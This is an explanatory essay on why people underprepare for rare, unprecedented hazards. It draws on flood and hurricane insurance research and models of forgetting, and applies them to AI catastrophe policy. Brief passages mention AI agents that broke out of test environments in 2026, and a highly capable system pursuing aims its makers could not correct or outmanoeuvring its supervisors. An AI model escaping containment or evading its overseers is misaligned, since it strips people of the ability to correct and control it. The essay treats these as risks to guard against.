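# Public demand for precaution against unprecedented hazards, and what it implies for AI catastrophe policy

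## What is the problem with hazards nobody has lived through?

An unprecedented hazard is one that nobody making decisions today has experienced at full scale. People have to judge its likelihood from description, theory or analogy because they have no memory of it and no series of past cases to count. Examples include a super-volcanic eruption, an engineered pandemic and a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

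Societies mostly learn safety from accidents. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, the Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener (2020) gives the example of car airbags, which at first saved adults but killed children. The remedy was to make children ride in the back and to fit airbags that adjust to the person in the seat. This was possible because the early deaths left society able to count them, find the cause and change the rules. Governments have made the same process routine through safety boards that investigate crises and periodic reviews of technical standards, which use experience to improve the rules.

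The sequence fails if the first full-scale accident is too large to learn from. Precaution then has to come before the experience that normally persuades people to accept it. In a democracy, that is a political problem as well as a technical one, because legislators need public support, or at least public tolerance, to spend money or restrict an industry to prevent a kind of disaster no voter remembers. The central question is whether that support can exist before such a disaster happens.

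### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, even if the harm never happens. A river that could flood a town is a hazard even in a dry year. *Hazard*, an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), includes human activities as well as natural processes in its definition, so a dangerous technology qualifies. The definition excludes armed conflict, which has its own body of international law.

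A precaution is any costly step taken in advance to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as fitting a smoke alarm. The term is broader than the "precautionary principle" of environmental law. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes the strongest forms of that principle as putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. A person can want a lot of precaution and still reject that rule.

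Prevention is public spending or regulation before a disaster, such as building a levee. Relief is help afterwards, such as a government cheque to a family whose house has flooded. Preparedness, such as a stockpile of masks, counts as prevention here because taxpayers must fund it before a disaster. Disaster managers often classify it differently. For example, ODM's *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, a copy of the UN definitions that Dominica's disaster office publishes, groups preparedness with response and recovery.

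A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that falls short of the full catastrophe but could persuade people to act against it. A small example is a pan fire that blackens the kitchen ceiling and prompts the household to buy an extinguisher. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance, as when a driver falls asleep, drifts across the centre line and wakes in an empty lane. Workplace safety officers use the term more broadly. The University of Utah's *A near miss* gives the American definition, which covers any unplanned event that could have done damage but did not, and doesn't mention luck. The difference matters because a disaster averted only by luck is evidence of danger, while one stopped by a working safeguard is partly evidence of safety. An event can be both a near miss and a warning shot, but many near misses persuade nobody. They are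 common at work and people often ignore them, according to OSHwiki, a European workplace-safety reference site.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the tragedy of the commons, the best-known account of how groups fail to protect themselves, the problem is incentives. Each fishing crew on a shared sea gains from one more boatload while everyone shares the loss, so the stock collapses although no crew wanted that. But the crews can watch the catch shrink year by year, and societies can learn from that experience to organise and enforce quotas.

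Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, described a different failure, the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks. With no visible sign such as a shrinking fish catch to draw their attention, people may neglect the danger even when acting against it would serve their own interests. Wiener names three main causes.

The first is the "unavailability heuristic". People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. A recent plane crash makes flying feel dangerous. The same habit leads people to neglect events that have never happened, because they have no examples to recall. Sunstein and Zeckhauser write in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people may take excessive precautions against dangers they can easily recall and neglect those they cannot.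 Governments also often act on a risk after a crisis has alarmed the public, but a one-time catastrophe has no earlier crisis to prompt them.

The second cause is mass numbing. The psychologist Paul Slovic's work suggests that feeling flattens as the number of deaths grows, and may even decline. If every life counted equally, concern would rise in proportion to the number of deaths, and a million deaths would matter a thousand times as much as a thousand. There is a case for an even steeper rise, since the largest losses also destroy the communities that would recover from smaller ones. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a talk at the OECD, presented these possible curves together. People respond most strongly to a single identified victim, and a global catastrophe is about as far from that as a harm can be.

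Underdeterrence is a failure of law and politics. Courts and voters deter risk-taking by holding people responsible for harm after it happens, which works badly for extreme harms. A firm may expect a bailout, or the disaster may destroy the institutions that were supposed to pay or to punish. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion sells a product that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A $50 million annual safety programme that removed the danger would save society far more than it cost, but the firm would lose money on it. In the 2010 talk Wiener also listed short-termism, meaning that nobody earns a near-term financial or political reward for preventing something remote.

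Wiener therefore argues in the 2016 article that the inability to learn from experience justifies precaution better than uncertainty does. Advocates of precaution usually appeal to uncertainty, arguing that we should act now because nobody knows how bad the danger is. But uncertainty alone can be a reason to start small. A regulator unsure about a new drug can license it for a few patients, watch what happens and adjust. This works as long as the mistakes are survivable. In the 2020 essay, Wiener argues that it stops working for extreme global risks, which are too rare for regulators or the public to gain experience of them, too massive to stir sympathy, and too devastating for anyone to wait and learn. Wiener does not include regional and local catastrophes, because a society can try to prevent them and also learn from those that happen.

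The argument gives a reason to act early, but it doesn't settle how much to do or which hazards to act against. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) offers a partial rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This rule helps less with a long list of dangers than with a single one, and as Wiener observed, the lower the probabilities one considers, the more scenarios there are. Precautions can also carry catastrophic risks. In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the economists Noy and Uher (2022) rank AI as probably the most dangerous of the four hazards they survey, but they also think it might help people avert pandemics or nuclear war. If they are right on both counts, a long halt to AI development would lower the risk from AI but might raise the risk from pandemics or nuclear war.

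Wiener's account also predicts that experts will worry more than the public about the rarest catastrophes, because experts can work from models and do not need a vivid event. Ordinarily the public worries more than experts do about dramatic, memorable dangers. The evidence that the public worries less about the rarest catastrophes is mixed. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 109 papers, reports that people find a hazard especially threatening when it inspires dread and when it is new and hard to observe, and rare catastrophes score high on both counts. Yet the review also finds that people often neglect low-probability events because they do not know of them or never consider them. Both findings can hold, because the high ratings come from people whom a researcher has just asked about the hazard and the neglect comes from people whom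 nobody has asked.

### What "public demand" can mean

"Public demand" for precaution can therefore refer to at least three things, and they often come apart:

- An opinion is the side a person takes when a pollster asks. Someone may say that the government should regulate AI more strictly, having given the matter no thought until that moment.
- Salience is how much an issue occupies people's attention and affects their votes. The same person, asked to name the country's most important problems, may mention housing and prices and never get to AI.
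- Willingness to bear a cost means accepting higher taxes, dearer products or slower services for the sake of safety, or voting against a candidate one would otherwise support.

A legislator who knows only that voters favour a safety bill can conclude that it would offend few of them. That helps, but it offers little protection against a determined industry or a rival who promises to spend the money on hospitals. If voters also consider the issue important, they have a reason to notice how the legislator votes, and if they are willing to pay for the policy, it has a chance of surviving once the costs arrive.

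Research on AI and on insurance suggests that people can support precaution in a poll without paying attention to the hazard or paying for protection against it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, judge that campaigns built around human extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no link to their own lives. Insurance purchases measure willingness to pay more directly than polls do. Behavioural economists widely accept that people buy too little cover against unlikely, severe losses, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for advanced AI. Some behavioural economists argue that worry makes people notice very small risks they would otherwise ignore, and that they then buy more cover. If so, people have to notice a risk before they will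 pay for protection against it.

### Why AI raises the question

An AI catastrophe here means harm from advanced AI on the scale of very many deaths or worse, through misuse or loss of human control. Misuse would include a group building a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Loss of control would mean a highly capable system pursuing aims its makers did not intend and could not correct. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds competitive races and organisational accidents as sources, and both could make misuse or loss of control more likely. No such catastrophe has occurred, and the AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 caused no mass harm. Experts disagree about the likelihood. Noy and Uher cite an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference that put the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100 at 5%, and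 the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, based on a survey of 272 experts, concludes that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. But when leading researchers signed a 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by sceptical researchers, replied that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance and disinformation.

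### How far AI resembles a rare natural hazard

No living voter has experienced a full-scale solar storm or an AI catastrophe, and a government that prepared well for either would have little to show for it. In 1989 a geomagnetic storm cut power to more than six million people in Quebec for about nine hours. The Carrington Event of 1859 was roughly three times as powerful, but it mostly disrupted telegraphs because the world had little electricity. Noy and Uher report estimates that a long, widespread blackout today would cost $1–2 trillion in its first year, though some engineers expect only a brief grid collapse. As with AI, the potential damage has grown with people's dependence on a technology. Official planning can add to the neglect of such hazards because a simple score that combines likelihood and impact can rank a rare catastrophe equal to a frequent nuisance, as McMillan and colleagues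 point out, and the catastrophe may then fall below the threshold for funding.

The comparison fails in four places, and each makes the politics of precaution harder.

- AI has no base rate, meaning no past frequency from which to start. Researchers disagree about Carrington-sized storms, with the usual figure at about one a century and another estimate at 0.46% to 1.88% per decade, but they are arguing over a physical record. For AI catastrophe there is none. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, see a further obstacle: analysts cannot even list the events to which they would attach probabilities.
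- AI changes fast. The sun behaves much the same from one election to the next, whereas developers replace AI systems within months. A safe record with last year's systems is weak evidence about next year's, and a rule may be out of date before officials enforce it.
- An industry profits from AI. Nobody earns money from solar storms, so nobody lobbies to keep them. AI companies stand to lose from some precautions, they know more than regulators about their own systems, and the underdeterrence argument applies to them directly. Their customers also gain from the technology and would share the cost of restricting it.
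- AI involves adversaries and rivals. A volcano does not look for the gap in a defence, and a criminal using AI does. A company or country that slows down may also find that a competitor has sped up.

Rivalry brings back the tragedy of the commons, so both tragedies can affect AI at once. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, found that cooperation on AI ethics has the best prospects in small groups, when cooperating requires little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high. If the unavailability heuristic keeps the perceived risk low, it weakens cooperation between rivals as well as voters' demand for precaution.

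*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises a serious objection to treating AI as a hazard without precedent. It argues that real AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", and that developers can learn from other high-risk fields. Engineers in those fields have often multiplied several small failure probabilities, some of them merely assumed, and then ignored the tiny result. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a standard example of an organisation failing to put together what its people knew about a risk. AI developers have good reason to learn from such cases, because careless organisations, overconfident estimates and ignored warnings could all contribute to an AI catastrophe. The cases are less help with controlling a system that can outmanoeuvre the people supervising it, because no other industry has had to do that.

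## Why do people underprepare for floods and hurricanes?

Floods and hurricanes happen often enough for experts to estimate the odds, and ways to limit the damage are well understood. But bad ones are rare in any one place, so many residents have never been through one. If people neglect dangers they have not experienced, as Wiener argues, researchers should find that many residents of flood zones have not taken precautions.

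Insurance is the easiest precaution to count. Standard home insurance in the United States does not cover floods, so owners need a separate policy, usually from the federal National Flood Insurance Program. About 4% of homeowners have flood insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). The federal programme has 4.55 million policies, and private companies had another 643,467 in May 2026. The 4% figure overstates underpreparation because many homes face little flood risk. Ten states account for over 83% of federal policies, according to the insurance regulators' association, NAIC (2026).

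Many homeowners lack flood insurance even in high-risk zones, where the official chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2021) matched houses to policies in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states from 2001 to 2017 and found that fewer than 60% of owners in those zones bought cover. The law requires owners there with federally backed mortgages to buy it, but the authorities do not enforce the rule. When Hurricane Sandy struck New York City in 2012, only 20% of households in the area it flooded had flood insurance, according to *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* (Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2015). In some of the North Carolina communities that Hurricane Helene hit hardest in 2024, the figure was below 1%, according to *Record 2025 US Flooding Highlights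 Urgent Need for Flood Insurance*, by Triple-I, an insurance-industry institute.

Owners can also raise a house above flood level. This costs about $5,000 during construction but $15,000 to $150,000 afterwards, and very few owners of existing houses do it. That may often be sensible, because Wagner calculates that an existing house would have to go through at least five modest floods before the work paid for itself, compared with two for a new house.

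Many people do little even when a storm is on its way. Before Hurricane Sandy, only 23% of residents right on the coast had planned where to go if they had to leave, according to Robert Meyer, a marketing professor at the Wharton School who surveyed them. Meyer told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, that people had enough beer, pizza and snacks for the night of the storm but were not ready for two weeks without power.

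### The arithmetic of a safe record

If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, independent of other years, the chance of no flood in *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 90% over 10 years, 74% over 30 and 37% over a century. Roughly three in four households that stay for 30 years will therefore see no flood in that time, and their experience will look much like that of a household on a hill. Asking the neighbours helps little, because a flood hits the whole street at once and they have had the same dry years.

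Years without a flood are only weak evidence that a house is safe. Suppose an owner thinks the yearly flood risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of thirty years without a flood is 74% if the risk is 1% and 97% if it is 0.1%. After thirty such years, the owner should lower the probability that the risk is 1% only from 50% to 43%, which is far too small a change to conclude that the house is safe.

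People who take precautions usually see no benefit from the money they spend. Meyer describes an owner who writes a big cheque for flood insurance, sees no flood, writes another the next year and begins to think about the television the money could have bought. Trial and error is a good way to learn most things, but in this case it leads people to stop paying for protection.

### Learning the odds by experience

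People tend to give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience than when they are told the odds, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, is based on experiments in which people were told the odds. It holds that people usually choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are, which ought to make them eager to insure, but this may not apply when they judge the risk of floods and hurricanes from experience.

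Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), using six pairs of gambles and 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half the students read the amounts and odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and every press drew one outcome. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so 25 students in each group answered each pair. The table shows amounts in points, worth two cents each.

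| Gamble with the better average result | Alternative | Chose the better average after reading the odds | Chose the better average after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
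| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if the samplers underweighted rare outcomes. Only the difference for the second pair was too small to rule out chance. The choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles buying insurance, with the certain loss as the premium. Most students who had read the odds chose the certain loss, while most samplers gambled. All 12 samplers who had seen the big loss less often than the odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as the odds implied.

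The students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons. In a short run of draws, a rare event is more likely to turn up too seldom than too often, and 78% of these students saw it less often than its true odds implied. Recent outcomes also seemed to count for more, since the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that sampling error explained almost all of the gap. When they replaced the true odds in the original data with the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted prospect theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds, which they did accurately. Prospect theory matched 63% of choices when applied to those estimates, but only 40% when applied to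 the true odds. On this view, people neglect rare events only because they haven't seen them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

Sampling error alone could explain much of the neglect in a flood zone, since residents can't observe another thirty years at will. The dispute over whether people also discount what they have seen matters more for choosing a remedy. If they only lack observations, supplying the missing ones should help, but if they also discount them, that may not be enough.

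The experiment also differs greatly from living on a flood plain. The largest loss was 64 cents, and the students had either a description or experience, whereas residents have both. People facing an unprecedented hazard also have both, because they have heard the warnings and lived through year after year in which nothing happened. Hertwig and colleagues tested description and experience separately, so their results cannot show which would influence people more when they have both.

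### What a recent flood does to people's estimates

The availability heuristic predicts that people who can't remember a flood will underrate the risk, and that people whose basement has just flooded may overrate it.

Botzen and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City six months after Hurricane Sandy, which had damaged about 70% of their homes. Most owners overestimated the probability of a flood, as measured against a model based on 549 simulated storms, and those who had been through more floods gave higher estimates. Owners' estimates differed little between zones on the official flood map. In the highest-risk zone, 46% expected floods more often than once a century, compared with 49% in the lowest-risk zone.

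Yet most owners underestimated the damage a flood would do, which would make insurance look less useful than it was. And 28% said the probability was too low to be concerned about. Wagner cites other surveys in which 60–70% of coastal homeowners underestimated their flood risk. The contrast with New York fits the availability heuristic, though the surveys also measured the true risk differently.

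### What residents misjudged as hurricanes approached

People who answer a survey after a storm may misremember what they thought beforehand. *The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception* (Meyer, Baker and colleagues, 2014) avoided this by surveying coastal residents while Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy were approaching in 2012. *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (Milch, Broad and colleagues, 2018) compared the results with those of similar telephone surveys before Hurricanes Earl (2010) and Irene (2011), with 2,331 respondents in total.

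Residents were paying attention, and nearly nine in ten had recently got information about the storm from television. They did not underrate the chance of a violent storm either. Before Isaac and Sandy they put the likelihood of hurricane-force winds, on average, at about five times the scientific estimate. Their mistakes were mostly about what the storm would do:

- They feared wind more than water, although flooding was the main threat. Before Isaac, 56% named wind as the greatest danger, and so did 40% of those living within 500 feet of the water.
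- Few expected to suffer themselves. Only 13% of people in Isaac's path and 17% in Sandy's thought they would come to any personal harm.
- They expected the trouble to be short. Residents of New Jersey and Delaware underestimated how long Sandy's effects would last, even after warnings that the power could be off for 7–10 days.

These errors can make bad preparation look sensible. Meyer points out that staying indoors is the right response to wind, so people who thought wind was the danger had a reason to stay in houses that were about to flood. The surveys therefore suggest that people don't always underprepare because they ignore rare events. With a hurricane days away, residents overestimated the chance of dangerous winds and prepared for wind rather than flooding.

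Only 7–10% of calls led to a completed interview, and most respondents were older homeowners with listed telephone numbers. Researchers also spoke to different people at each stage, so it was hard to tell whether individuals changed their minds. Later researchers questioned the same people repeatedly during each of three hurricane events between 2020 and 2022. *Collecting longitudinal perishable social science observations* reports that people updated their perceptions and behaviour over time.

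### Six biases

Meyer and Kunreuther (2017), in *The Ostrich Paradox*, attribute most failures to prepare to six biases. The evidence for them is uneven.

- Myopia means planning over too short a period. Before officials issued evacuation orders for Sandy, almost 60% of people in threatened areas said they would leave. Once the orders came, fewer than 40% did. Milch and colleagues think that the trouble of leaving had become vivid by then. The willing might simply have gone and stopped answering the telephone, but Meyer and colleagues saw no noticeable fall in the number of people at home.
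- Amnesia means forgetting past disasters too quickly. Milch and colleagues cite work by Trumbo and colleagues, who found that people's sense of hurricane risk declined during the three quiet years after the 2005 season, which had included Hurricane Katrina. Many people who bought flood insurance after Katrina also soon cancelled it.
- Optimism is the belief that the harm will fall on someone else, as with residents who expected hurricane-force winds but no injury to themselves. Meyer told Wharton Magazine that it was the most fundamental of the six. It can also mean giving a danger no thought at all once its probability seems low enough, according to Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*. The 28% of New York owners who were unconcerned fit that description.
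- Inertia means keeping to the status quo. Over 95% of homeowners carry general home insurance, which lenders usually require, but only 10% of Californian homeowners buy earthquake cover, according to Marcoux and Wagner (2023), in *Fifty Years of U.S. Natural Disaster Insurance Policy*. Wagner doubts that inertia explains much, because owners often buy a flood policy and let it lapse a year later. But an owner who does nothing at renewal time loses the cover, so inertia could cause the lapse as well.
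- Simplification means attending to only a few of the relevant facts. The focus on wind is one case. In addition, about half the respondents before Earl and Irene did not know how high a storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm pushes ashore, forecasters expected near their homes.
- Herding means copying other people. Meyer, Broad and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response*, built a simulated hurricane in which people could follow the news and hear neighbours' opinions before deciding what to do. In the field surveys, no more than 3% of people who planned to stay gave friends or relatives as their main reason. They may have copied their neighbours without noticing, however, and Milch and colleagues cite research by Wood and colleagues in which seeing others prepare was the best predictor of a household's own preparations.

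With six biases to choose from, an analyst can explain almost any failure to prepare after the fact. Myopia, optimism or inertia could each leave an owner uninsured, and the behaviour would look the same. To show that psychology is responsible, the analyst needs evidence against the ordinary reasons for not insuring.

### Price, budgets, information and relief

The high price of insurance, the simplest of those reasons, can hardly be the main obstacle. Wagner found that premiums in high-risk zones averaged only about two-thirds of expected payouts, and more than 40% of owners still had no policy. For a house with a 1% yearly chance of $150,000 in damage, the expected loss is $1,500 a year, so the premium at that rate would be $1,000. A cautious owner should be willing to pay somewhat more than $1,500 to be rid of the risk, but Wagner estimated that only about half would have paid even $1,500.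 Price does affect demand, since a 10% rise cuts purchases by about 2.5%.

The size of that discount depends heavily on Hurricane Katrina. Without it, average premiums and payouts in Wagner's data are about equal, so an owner who ignored the worst case would have thought the insurance was fairly priced when it was really a bargain. Wagner calculates that ignoring Katrina could explain about 45% of the gap between what insurance was worth to owners and what they would pay for it. Wagner's data end in 2017, and the federal programme has since moved towards charging each property for its own risk. About two-thirds of premiums rose in the first year of the new system, according to the Congressional Research Service.

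Tight budgets matter for some households but do not explain the general pattern. Premiums came to about 1% of median household income, and incomes in high-risk zones are generally above average. Wagner adds that many people buy insurance after a flood, which suggests they could have afforded it before, though the government requires people who receive disaster aid to buy a policy, which weakens this evidence. Some poorer owners may also have so little equity that they would rather abandon the mortgage than insure the house. But over 75% of owners had equity of at least 20%, roughly the average payout on a flood claim. A tight budget better explains why owners don't raise an existing house, because they would have to pay the full cost at once.

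Lack of information is harder to dismiss as a cause. Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021), in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, cite an insurance-industry study in which 43% of American households wrongly thought that their home insurance covered floods, a belief that would give them no reason to buy a separate policy. But in New York, 86% of the owners whom Botzen and colleagues surveyed knew or thought that they lived in a flood-prone area, and they still misjudged how likely a flood was and how much damage it would do. Economists disagree about how much owners know about their own risk. Wagner found no sign that owners knew more than insurers could learn from the height of the house. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), whose study also included lower-risk areas where flood insurance isn't required, found that riskier properties were more likely to be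 insured, which suggests that owners do know something about their risk.

The evidence on government relief is the most contested. Owners who expect the government to pay for repairs may skip insurance to save the premium, which economists call charity hazard. Landry and colleagues used a 2010 survey of Gulf Coast property owners and excluded anyone who might already have received aid, since recipients are required to insure. Among the remaining 548 households, those who expected to qualify for a home-repair grant were 25–42% less likely to have flood insurance. Landry and colleagues estimate that such expectations could leave 817,000 homes uninsured nationwide. But an earlier analysis of the same survey found that people who expected aid were more likely to insure. The new result depends on a statistical correction that uses past aid and local political representation to predict who would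 expect a grant.

Studies of actual aid have found smaller effects. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky 2018) found that grants to households reduced the amount of coverage people bought the next year by about 3%. The grants did not change how many people bought insurance, probably because recipients are required to buy it. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal money for clean-up and public rebuilding lowered the share of a county's households with insurance.

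Relief is also too small to explain most of the neglect. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the average federal grant to a household was $4,400, while the average flood insurance payout was $117,000. Wagner calculates that grants would have to average $54,000 to account for owners' low demand, well above the legal maximum of $33,000. Actual grants explain less than 15% of the gap. Owners surveyed by researchers expected aid to cover about 10% of their losses, which is close to the truth, so they don't seem to overestimate it. Landry and colleagues asked whether people expected to qualify for aid, but not how much they expected to get. The hope of a grant may therefore deter some owners from buying insurance without explaining why so many others value it below its expected payout.

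Misjudgement of the risk is the best-supported explanation, although Wagner reaches it partly by elimination and describes the contribution of many of the causes as uncertain. There is also direct evidence from a survey Wagner cites, in which about 40% of people in high-risk zones were "not at all worried" about a flood in the next decade. When officials redraw a flood map to show more risk, house prices fall, but much less in places that have recently flooded. If prices fell only because the new map made insurance more expensive, a recent flood should make no difference. The pattern makes more sense if buyers learned something from the map that a flood would already have taught them. It does not show whether buyers had never heard of the risk or had heard of it and thought it would not happen to them.

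## How does behaviour change after a disaster, and for how long?

A flood persuades some people to protect themselves. More households buy flood insurance in the following year, but the increase usually fades. Estimates of how long it lasts range from three years to about fifteen, partly because some of the new buyers have not changed their minds about the risk and buy insurance only to meet the conditions of disaster aid.

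### Insurance before and after 643 floods

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked flood insurance in 10,841 American communities from 1990 to 2007. During those years, presidents declared 643 flood disasters, and 92% of the counties in the data had at least one. A community counted as flooded if the federal government paid for at least one public repair or clean-up job there.

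Gallagher used an event study, which lines places up by the time since an event instead of by calendar year. If one town flooded in 1993 and another in 2001, those years both count as year 0. Gallagher compared the number of insurance policies per person in each later year with the number in the year before the flood, after removing lasting differences between communities and anything that affected a whole state in a given year, such as a recession. The remaining difference is the effect of the flood, provided that chance decides which year a flood hits a given town. That assumption seems reasonable, since insurance take-up was flat in the years before a flood and one year's flooding did not help to predict the next year's.

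The number of flood insurance policies rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its old level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. When a town flooded again, the same rise and fall followed. The 9% is relative to the existing number of policies, so if 20% of a town's households had cover before the flood, only about 22% would have it at the peak.

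The effect on flood insurance take-up may have lasted longer than nine years, because what remained could have been too small to detect. In a longer dataset, from 1980 to 2007, the peak was about the same but the effect took about 15 years to disappear, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016* (2016), a summary of Gallagher's work.

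### Why the purchases are evidence about beliefs

Flood insurance did not get cheaper after floods, so a fall in price does not explain any rise in purchases. The federal programme set its rates nationally and charged a flooded house the same as before. From 1996 to 2005, rates rose by about 0.6% a year after inflation for newer buildings and 1.5% for older ones. Owners who buy more insurance at nearly the same price probably value it more than they did.

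People who bought flood insurance after a flood most likely changed their minds about the probability of a flood rather than about how much damage floods do. Purchases rose about as much after cheap floods as after expensive ones, even though federal aid ranged from under $1 to more than $12,000 per resident.

Gallagher's evidence from television is more telling because it concerns people who were not flooded. Each American county belongs to a television market, an area that shares the same local news. After a flood, communities that had not flooded but shared a market with a flooded county had about 3% more flood insurance policies. That was roughly a third of the increase in flooded communities, and it lasted six years. Stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Purchases also rose more when the flood covered more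 of the market.

People's reactions to a flood elsewhere seem to have depended more on seeing it on the news than on what it implied about their own risk. In large television markets such as Minneapolis's, which stretches for more than 400 miles, households far from the flood reacted as much as households near it. They reacted no more strongly when the flooded area included the county whose flood history most resembled their own. Communities near a flood but in a different television market hardly reacted, except in the closest county.

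Households bought 1–5% more flood insurance after floods hit their friends in distant places, according to research by Hu cited in *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take-Up* (Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own study of social media from 2014 to 2018 found that insurance was less likely to rise in counties with unusually little posting during a flood. But it was more likely to rise in counties with unusually little posting in the months afterwards, the opposite of what the researchers expected. These are correlations based on the number of posts, so they can't show what people read or whether it changed their minds.

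### A model of forgetting

Buying insurance after a flood need not be a mistake. A flood is evidence, and a careful owner should raise the estimate of the risk at least a little. Gallagher therefore compared owners' behaviour with a Bayesian model, which combines a starting belief with the record of what has happened since. The model's estimate of *p*, the yearly chance of a flood, is:

E[*p*] = (*S* + α) / (*t* + α + β)

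Here *t* is the number of years on record and *S* is the number of those years with a flood. The constants α and β describe the starting belief. Before there is any record, the estimate is α / (α + β), and the larger α + β is, the more evidence it takes to shift the estimate. Every year counts equally, so after a long record one more flood changes the estimate little.

In a second version, older years count for less. Gallagher replaces *S* and *t* with weighted totals:

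*S*′ = Σ *y*ₛ δᵗ⁻ˢ  and  *t*′ = Σ δᵗ⁻ˢ

The sums run over every year *s* from the first to the latest, *t*, and *y*ₛ is 1 if year *s* had a flood and 0 if it did not. The weight δ sets how quickly the owner forgets. If δ is 1, the owner forgets nothing and the formula is the same as before. If δ is 0.8, last year counts 80% as much as this year, the year before that 64%, and the year 20 years ago about 1%.

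Suppose a town has 50 years of records, with floods in years 10 and 30, and floods again in year 51. Two owners share a starting belief of 4%, with α = 1 and β = 24. One remembers every year equally and the other forgets at δ = 0.8. Their estimates of the yearly risk are:

| Time | Full memory | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the flood in year 51 | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Just after it | 5.3% | 6.7% |
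| After 4 dry years | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| After 9 dry years | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| After 24 dry years | 4.0% | 3.3% |

The owner with full memory raises the estimate by almost a third and needs 24 dry years to bring it back to 4%. The forgetful owner's estimate nearly doubles, then loses almost nine-tenths of the increase in nine years. The forgetful owner is too alarmed just after the flood and not alarmed enough for most of the time between floods. Such a person is most likely to buy insurance just after a flood and will probably have dropped it before the next one.

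Real owners behaved more like the forgetful one. Gallagher found that the full-memory model predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. Among the versions that fitted the data acceptably, the best always had δ below 1.

For a hazard that has never happened, *S* is zero and the estimate is α / (*t* + α + β), which depends heavily on the starting belief. In the example, 50 years without a flood would lower the first owner's estimate from 4% to 1.3%, but the forgetful owner's only to 3.3%, because that owner forgets the dry years too. So forgetting alone does not explain why people neglect a danger nobody has seen. A low starting belief could explain it, and so could reading too much into a run of safe years. The model also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is a poor assumption for AI.

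What looks like forgetting in the model may be turnover among residents. About 5.5% of a typical county's residents are new each year, and they may not know about a flood that happened before they arrived. Gallagher built a version of the model in which people consider only the years they have lived in a place, and for many starting beliefs it could match the rise and fall in insurance without any forgetting. The direct evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance fell back quickly in towns with growing populations and stayed close to its new level in shrinking ones, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ reliably from counties with few. Gallagher had only community totals, so the data cannot show whether the people who dropped their policies had lived through the flood. A policy to raise insurance may only need to tell newcomers about the last flood, but long-standing residents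 have already lived through it, which is the strongest lesson available.

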